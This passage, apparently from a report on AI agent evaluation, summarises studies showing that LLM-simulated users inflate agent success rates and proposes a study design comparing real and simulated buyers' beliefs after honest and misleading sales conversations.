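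Simulated users can also make an agent's work look easier than it is. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench, the predecessor of the telephone-support benchmark described earlier. When three leading models played the user, it succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time. Small models without training as assistants made the tasks too hard, lowering success by about 15 points. Simulators trained to behave like users came within 10.3 points of the human result. Phan and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to models being more helpful and explicit than real users, who can be vague or impatient.

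Training can make simulated users more natural. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, count a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of what the user wants, ends properly and could pass for a real one. Their trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user, sounded natural only 10.2% of the time. But a simulated customer can sound natural and still be far too trusting, and neither study measured beliefs.

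### Asking people before and after

A developer can adapt Pohl and colleagues' design to test a simulated television buyer. The developer would recruit people like the shop's customers, give each a requirement such as 8K, and ask them to estimate the probability that a particular set meets it. Each person would then read a conversation with the agent, estimate the probability again and say whether they would buy the set. The simulated buyer would receive the same requirement, starting belief and conversation as the person it represents. Fixed conversations make this matching possible, because two people who talk freely to an agent will soon receive different messages.

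The comparison should cover more than the average belief:

- the average difference between each person's final belief and the simulated one, which reveals a bias towards trust or suspicion
- the average size of that difference, compared with the error from assuming that nobody changes their mind
- the share of people who do not change their belief at all
- the share who buy, for honest and misleading conversations separately

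The last comparison matters most for regret. A simulated buyer who trusts every message would match people well in honest conversations but badly in misleading ones. If the differences between people and their simulated counterparts have a standard deviation of 0.3, an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.1 requires about 70 pairs for each kind of conversation.

Asking people about resolution beforehand may make them pay more attention to it than ordinary customers would. A second group, asked only afterwards, would show whether this happens. Stated probabilities are also imprecise. Asking some people the same question twice, with no conversation in between, would show how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect simulator.
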